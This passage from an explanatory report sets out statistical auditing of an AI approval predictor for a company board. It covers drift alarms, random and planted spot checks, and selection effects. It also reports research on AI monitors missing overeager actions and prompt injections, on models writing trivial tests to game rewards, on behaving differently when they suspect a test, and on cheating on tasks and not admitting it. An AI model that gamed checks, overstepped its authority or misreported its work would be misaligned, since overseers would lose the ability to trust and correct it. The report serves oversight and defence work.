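The alarm threshold depends on how much the raters disagree. Kong and colleagues score the AI judge and each human rater against the majority label. The judge passes if its score is no more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. When a week's cases are unusually hard, the raters disagree more and the acceptable range widens, so the judge doesn't fail over cases that people also find uncertain. Netflix also applies the test separately to new titles.

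After an alarm, Netflix would revise the judge's instructions using the new labels. A person would have to review the revision before it went live, and the previous version would remain available in case of problems. The judge stayed within the acceptable range throughout a five-week test with tens of millions of viewers, so this procedure remains untested in live use. The human reviewers still found problems that had not shown up in the scores, such as explanations that compared two stand-up specials with similar labels but very different cultural settings.

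A board that adopted this rule would need to choose the measure carefully. Suppose five directors agree with the majority verdict on 94%, 95%, 96%, 97% and 98% of decisions. The average is 96% and the standard deviation is about 1.6 points, so the lower limit is about 92.8%. A predictor that endorsed everything would pass, because it would agree with the freight company's board 95.68% of the time. Netflix avoids this problem by giving most weight to the share of bad explanations that the judge catches. The auditor should likewise apply the test to the missed-rejection rate.

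The rule has other weaknesses. Careless raters disagree more, which widens the range and makes it easier for a bad judge to pass. Each rater also helps determine the majority label, which raises the raters' scores and makes the test harder for the judge. Running a separate test every week on several measures will eventually produce false alarms. The e-process avoids that last problem, but Netflix's range is useful for showing what level of agreement is realistic.

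### Reusing an old correction

When the company replaces one of its AI systems, it is risky for the auditor to keep correcting the predictor's verdicts with its old error rates. Ameur and colleagues show why in their study of AI judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task by reading its trajectory, the record of its actions and results. They cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three AI judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps would look worse than it is, even if the judge isn't told which agent it is grading.

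Let *θ* be a new system's true approval rate. Let *q*₁ and *q*₀ be the shares of approvable and objectionable decisions that the predictor classified correctly for the old systems, and *q*₁′ and *q*₀′ the same shares for the new one. If the auditor applies the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old rates, the error in the estimated approval rate, in a large sample, is

[*θ*(*q*₁′ − *q*₁) + (1 − *θ*)(*q*₀ − *q*₀′)] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

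For the freight company, *q*₁ is 98.3% and *q*₀ is 55.6%. Suppose the board would approve 90% of a new claims system's decisions, but the predictor detects only 30% of the objectionable ones because they are of an unfamiliar kind. The auditor would then overestimate the approval rate by 0.1 × 0.256/0.539, or 4.7 percentage points, and report 94.7%. A competing system with a true rate of 92% and familiar mistakes would be accurately estimated at 92%, so it would look worse even though the board would prefer it.

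Ameur and colleagues tested the old-rates method on four partly simulated agents. Its estimates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points, and it never ranked the four correctly in 250 attempts. When the researchers instead corrected the judge using human labels for a random sample of each agent's own trajectories, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

They also tried measuring the judge's error rates separately for 48 kinds of trajectory, defined by length, type of task and use of tools. Even with 4,800 human labels, the average error was 7.7 points, partly because many kinds had too few labels. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's trajectories reduced the error to about 2 points. The researchers haven't yet tried this with live AI judges, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the simulation. Each new or substantially changed system needs its own random spot checks.

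### After an alarm

If the customs monitor raises an alarm, the auditor first collects more evidence, since the alarm could be false. For instance, the board could review another 100 endorsed customs decisions. The new verdicts also give a better estimate of the false endorsement rate, because the verdicts that set off an alarm tend to exaggerate it. If the board rejects 20 of the 100, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 13% to 29%.

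Meanwhile, the company should stop relying on the predictor for customs decisions. It can keep using it elsewhere as long as the other monitors raise no alarms. The predictor had been endorsing about 370 customs decisions a week. Trained delegates would need about 62 hours a week to judge that many at ten minutes each. If that is too much time, the company could postpone decisions that aren't urgent or temporarily limit the sums the customs system can commit.

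The auditor can start with the explanations that are quickest to check. It takes minutes to run the predictor on the anchors or compare the makeup of this quarter's log with last quarter's, but days to put old decisions to the board again or read the rejected ones for a common theme.

The right remedy depends on the cause of the drift. If a supplier's update changed the predictor, the company can restore the previous version. If the customs system has started doing something the board objects to, the company should correct that system, since training the predictor to reject the system's decisions would not fix the cause. If the mix of cases has shifted toward difficult ones, the predictor may need more examples of them or a stricter threshold for endorsement. If the directors have changed their views, they should first confirm that they meant to change them. The company then has to retrain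 the predictor on their new verdicts and drop the old ones that conflict with them.

Retraining doesn't always help. Kleinkop and colleagues simulated drift in AI judges of customer-service conversations and found that repeatedly revising a judge's instructions could restore its performance. But no revision method or schedule worked best everywhere, and the judges received accurate human feedback after every item, which no board could provide. Kleinkop and colleagues also warn that fixing known mistakes can cause new ones in cases the judge used to handle well. The company should therefore test a revised predictor on the whole log, not just on customs.

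The final test needs new verdicts because the company used the earlier ones to find and fix the problem. If the board reviews 59 new customs endorsements and rejects none, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the false endorsement rate there is below 5%. A predictor that had returned to its old rate of 2% would pass this test only 30% of the time. Reviewing 124 endorsements and allowing up to two rejections supports the same claim and raises the chance of passing to 55%. Once the predictor passes, the auditor resets the customs score to 1 and the company can rely on the predictor for customs again.

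## What random spot checks miss

### Rare and severe decisions

Imagine that 5 of the freight company's 100,000 decisions in a quarter are disastrous, such as handing a load of explosives to an unlicensed carrier. If the auditor draws 400 decisions at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the five is

1 − 0.996⁵ ≈ 2%.

The board would have to read about 13,000 decisions for an even chance of seeing a disastrous one, and about 45,000 for a 95% chance. Waiting doesn't help much either. Over ten years the company would make 200 disastrous decisions, and there is a 45% chance that the spot checks would include none of them.

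The best protection is for the board to read every potentially disastrous decision before it takes effect. The top-stakes stratum described earlier held 40 decisions worth more than $250,000 each. It should also include decisions that are dangerous for other reasons, such as those about hazardous cargo or safety complaints. If four of the five disasters are in that stratum, the board will see all four. But full review works only for dangers that someone can describe in advance, so the fifth disaster, which looks routine, has only a 0.36% chance of being among the other 360 reviews.

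For the remaining dangers, the auditor can at least test the predictor on dangerous cases collected or invented for the purpose. The developers of two major coding tools have done this. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second agent decides whether Codex may take an action outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720.

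OpenAI tested Auto-review on a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox, all of which users had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. The figure shows how rarely Auto-review blocks acceptable work. It is weak evidence of whether Auto-review rejects the requests it should, because a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The freight company would have the same problem if it tested its predictor only on the 95,680 decisions that the board would approve. The predictor endorses 98.3% of those, but the test would include none of its 1,920 false endorsements.

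Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous cases, so they tested safety on synthetic ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent goes further than the user wanted, for example by weakening a security setting. It also denied 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. That figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and researchers often agreed. A score on synthetic cases therefore depends partly on who decides what counts as dangerous.

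Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes a March 2026 test of the mode's classifier on 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions. The classifier missed 9 of them (17%). The 95% Wilson interval is 9% to 30%, so the true miss rate could be about half or nearly twice the reported one. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company. That interval is narrower, at 4.4% to 7.3%, but it applies only to invented cases of a single kind.

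The 52 real cases were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same things people do, its true miss rate is higher than 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, which didn't authorize it to overwrite the project's history. An endorsement predictor could make a similar mistake by treating the board's approval of one large discount as permission for others.

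Neither company's test gives a false endorsement rate, the share of approved actions that are dangerous, because that rate also depends on how common dangerous actions are. With Anthropic's 17% miss rate, it would be about 0.9% if one proposed action in 20 were dangerous, but only about 0.02% if one in 1,000 were. Estimating how common dangerous actions are requires a random sample of real actions. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

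### Planted decisions

An auditor can run this kind of test by planting decisions with known answers among the real ones. The answers might come from a written rule or from the board's earlier verdict after full discussion. If the auditor plants 100 objectionable decisions and the predictor rejects 90, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 83% to 94%. A random sample of 400 would contain far fewer objectionable decisions. The company must make sure its systems never carry out a planted decision, and the auditor must exclude the planted cases from the estimates for the log.

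A test made up only of objectionable decisions would reward a predictor that rejects everything. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this in a test of approval systems for coding agents by pairing each of 102 dangerous tasks with a "safe twin", which had the same request and command but ran harmless code. The freight company's auditor could similarly plant two claims for a damaged pallet that are identical except for a bank record in one showing that the customer has already received the money.

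Planted decisions can also test the directors, who should know that some files are planted but not which ones. Only the dangerous commands planted among their permission prompts revealed how inattentive Anthropic's testers were. If the freight company's directors reject 16 of 20 planted decisions, they probably miss some real ones as well. Dividing the measured false endorsement rate of 2% by their 80% detection rate gives a corrected rate of 2.5%, but with only 20 planted cases, it could be anywhere from about 2.2% to 3.4%.

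This correction assumes that planted and real cases are equally hard to spot. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, was more cautious in a study of AI models that cheat on cybersecurity tasks. It used examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how often its automated monitor missed cheating, but still treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Auditors also can't plant a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of, and OpenAI warns that purpose-built tests tend to focus on situations where something has gone wrong before.

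### Decisions chosen for their predicted approval

An AI system that can consult the predictor might draft several versions of a decision and submit the one with the highest predicted approval. This makes the predictor's errors more common among the chosen decisions than among typical ones, even if the predictor is right on average.

Suppose a system chooses between two equally good drafts, and a predictor independently overstates or understates each draft's chance of approval by five percentage points, with equal probability. The predictor's average error across all drafts is zero. But if the system picks the draft with the higher score, it gets an overstated one unless both are understated, which happens a quarter of the time. The chosen draft's score is therefore too high by an average of 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 points. With ten drafts, it is almost always too high by the full five points.

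A few large errors do more damage. Let 99 drafts in 100 have a 95% chance of approval, which the predictor estimates correctly. The predictor gives the remaining draft a 99% chance because it misreads a contract clause, when the true chance is 30%. If the system always chooses the draft with the highest score, the results are:

| Drafts per decision | Chance that the chosen draft is a misjudged one | Average predicted approval | Board would approve |
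|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 20 | 18% | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 97.5% | 53.8% |

Predicted approval rises as real approval falls. Picking the option with the highest score is enough to cause this, even if the system has no information about the predictor's weaknesses.

Training a system to earn approval can have the same effect. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write tests for a program and then write code that passed them. The model earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the whole sequence of steps, it learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on good tests it hadn't seen. The researchers then trained the model to maximize the reward for each step separately, so it gained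 nothing from making the later step easier. It earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

This method doesn't prevent single actions that look better than they are, which a system finds when it searches through drafts. There is also evidence that the problem can grow with training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favor what a grader preferred over what OpenAI's leadership had said it wanted. If the freight company trained its systems on predicted approval, the predictor would play the role of the grader, and the board that of the leadership.

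Allowing a second attempt after a rejection is a milder form of selection. Both coding tools tell the agent why an action was denied so it can look for a safer approach, and at OpenAI it finds an acceptable one more than half the time. But retrying also gives an unacceptable action another chance to be approved. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of being wrongly approved, at least one of three would be approved 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because an agent's attempts tend to resemble each other. Auto-review stops the agent after repeated denials, and Claude Code stops it and turns to the user after three in a row or 20 in total. The freight company should log rejected attempts under the same reference number as the final decision, so the auditor can put decisions that took several attempts in a separate stratum.

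Spot checks detect the effect of selection well as long as the auditor samples decisions the company has carried out. A test on typical drafts would find a gap of only 0.7 points between predicted and real approval. If the system chooses among 20 drafts, the gap among the decisions carried out is 12.6 points. A random sample of those decisions will show the larger gap, on average, even if the auditor doesn't know that the system writes more than one draft.

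The result applies only to the number of drafts the systems were considering at the time. If the company raised that number from 20 to 100, the share of decisions the board would reject would rise from 17% to 46%. The anchor set would not detect this, because neither the predictor nor the board would have changed. The company should therefore log how many drafts its systems consider and treat a large increase like a new system. It can also hide the predictor's scores from its systems and give them only a yes or no. In this example, both kinds of draft would get a yes, so the systems would no longer favor the misjudged ones.

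### Systems that suspect a test

A system might also act differently when it suspects that someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One of its findings concerns a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese-language news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

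A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic looked for cases where it did by examining the model's internal workings during automated audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found evidence linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

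In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the explanation was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. An auditor therefore can't correct a test result by assuming that the model behaves somewhat worse in real use.

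Randomly sampling decisions after they are made avoids this problem. Suppose the claims system treats 30% of cases as possible tests, and the board would reject 1% of its decisions in those cases and 5% in the others. The true rejection rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%. A staged inspection that the system always treated as a possible test would give 1%. A random sample from the closed log draws both kinds of decision in proportion, so it gives 3.8% on average. This estimate would be sound even if the system treated every case as a possible test, because that would be its normal behavior. It might stop being sound if the company ended the spot checks and the system could detect the change.

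Planted decisions may be recognizable because they exist only as tests. The auditor can make them harder to recognize by building them from real records, such as by changing one fact in an old claim. Similarly, OpenAI's method for testing new models in *predicting llm safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from real conversations with an earlier model, after removing details that could identify the users.

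### Facts missing from the file

Random sampling doesn't ensure that the file is accurate or complete. If the claims system left an important fact out of the only record of a settlement, the predictor and the board might both approve the payment, and the auditor would count this as agreement.

A system's own explanations can't replace independent records. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A model that doesn't deny what it did can still give an invalid explanation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which a model under test tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In simulated repeats, the model often concluded that its targets were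 part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

A summary can mislead even if every fact in it is correct. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model first summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had designed the data so that using nationality would improve the score. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model described the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, and its decisions depended on the difference. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing, and a director reading such a summary would have no reason to object.

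Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't use them to talk the classifier into a bad decision, and including both kinds of text made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Without them, the classifier can't always determine where a fact came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. The auditor's staff can avoid this problem by including the source of each fact in the directors' files.

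Some harms don't appear in the original records either. For example, the text of a command may not show what it will do. Wu and colleagues describe a routine cleanup command that deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another.

The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox and gives a separate AI reviewer a short report of what the command did. If the reviewer objects, Caper undoes the command. On 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. On the 102 dangerous tasks with safe twins, where the danger was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others. Caper blocked only 1% of the safe twins. Giving the reviewer predicted effects instead of observed ones also reduced harm, but not the number of safe commands the reviewer blocked.

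A company can investigate some decisions afterward, even though it can't try out a settlement in a sandbox first. The auditor's staff could pick 30 of the sampled decisions at random and, for each one, phone the customer, check the bank payment and inspect the damaged goods. At five hours each and $60 an hour, this would cost $9,000 a quarter. The directors would give their usual verdict first and a second one after reading the findings. If the findings would change the verdict in 5% of cases, the chance of finding at least one such case is 79%. At 1%, the chance is only 26%, so it makes sense to combine the results over several quarters.

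The investigators need to be independent of the systems they are checking. Apollo Research describes a pilot in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on their work. The freight company's investigators could have a similar right to tell the board which records or people they couldn't get access to.

### Principals shaped by the organization

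The directors learn about the freight business largely from the company they are judging. If its reports keep describing late deliveries as unavoidable, the board may start to accept delays that it would once have rejected. A predictor trained on the board's recent verdicts will then predict that the board will accept them. The measured false endorsement rate might fall from 2% to 1% even though the company had not improved.

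This can happen without anyone intending it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even under their own training method, a system trained on human approval has an incentive to make the person think an action will turn out well. Asking the board to judge old cases again, as described in the previous section, can show that its standards have changed, but not whether the directors have learned something about the business or merely got used to how the company behaves.

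Showing the directors how decisions turned out can be a risky way to solve this if their verdicts are then used for training. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal to reduce AI flattery by showing people the simulated outcome of an action before they rate it, but they warn against training on approval that depends on outcomes. When they tried such training in the loan experiment, using a fixed copy of the model to make the final decision, the summaries again began to carry information about nationality. If the freight company's directors revise their verdicts after learning the outcomes, the company should consider this risk before using the revised verdicts to train its systems.

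An outside panel of three people who know the freight industry but don't read the company's reports could also judge 100 of the same files each year. If the panel approved 95 in the first year and 85 in the third, while the board approved 98 both times, the company's conduct may have moved away from what outsiders consider normal, and the board's standards may have shifted with it. The results could also reflect the small samples or the panel knowing less about the company's customers. The panel's verdicts have no authority because its members are not principals, but the board could discuss the 13 or more third-year files that it approved and the panel didn't, and decide whether it stands by those approvals.

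The directors can also get some of their information from sources other than the company's AI systems. For example, they could read a random selection of customers' letters in full, or visit a depot and talk to drivers.

### Searching for disagreement

Random sampling is a slow way to find individual mistakes. Auditors can usually find more by starting with customer complaints, new types of decision and cases where a second predictor disagrees with the first. They can also use red-teaming, which means trying to construct decisions that the predictor wrongly endorses. At OpenAI, red-teaming by people and by AI found cases, not apparent from the 99.1% approval rate, in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands.

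The auditor has to report these searches separately from the random sample. If a search turned up 60 suspicious endorsements and the board rejected 12 of them, adding all 60 to the earlier random sample would raise the measured false endorsement rate from 2.1% to 4.5%, which would not be an accurate rate for either the log or the suspicious cases. A search that finds nothing can't lower the estimate either, since the auditor may have looked in the wrong places.

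OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has separate parts on the methods for checking the monitors that watch its own AI agents: tests with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also separates the methods for testing the models themselves and explains where each falls short.

The freight company's directors could divide their 400 verdicts like this:

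| Part of the audit | Verdicts | Used to estimate rates for the log? |
|---|---|---|
| All top-stakes decisions | 40 | Yes, as a separate stratum |
| Random spot checks | 300 | Yes |
| Planted decisions | 20 | No |
| Targeted searches | 40 | No |

With 300 random checks instead of 400, the margin of error for the approval rate grows from about 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points. In return, the board sees every decision in the top-stakes stratum, learns how attentive its own members are and can use 40 checks to look into its suspicions. A decision that turns up in both the random draw and a targeted search still counts in the random sample. Removing it would make the predictor look better than it is, because the targeted search picks out the decisions most likely to be wrong.
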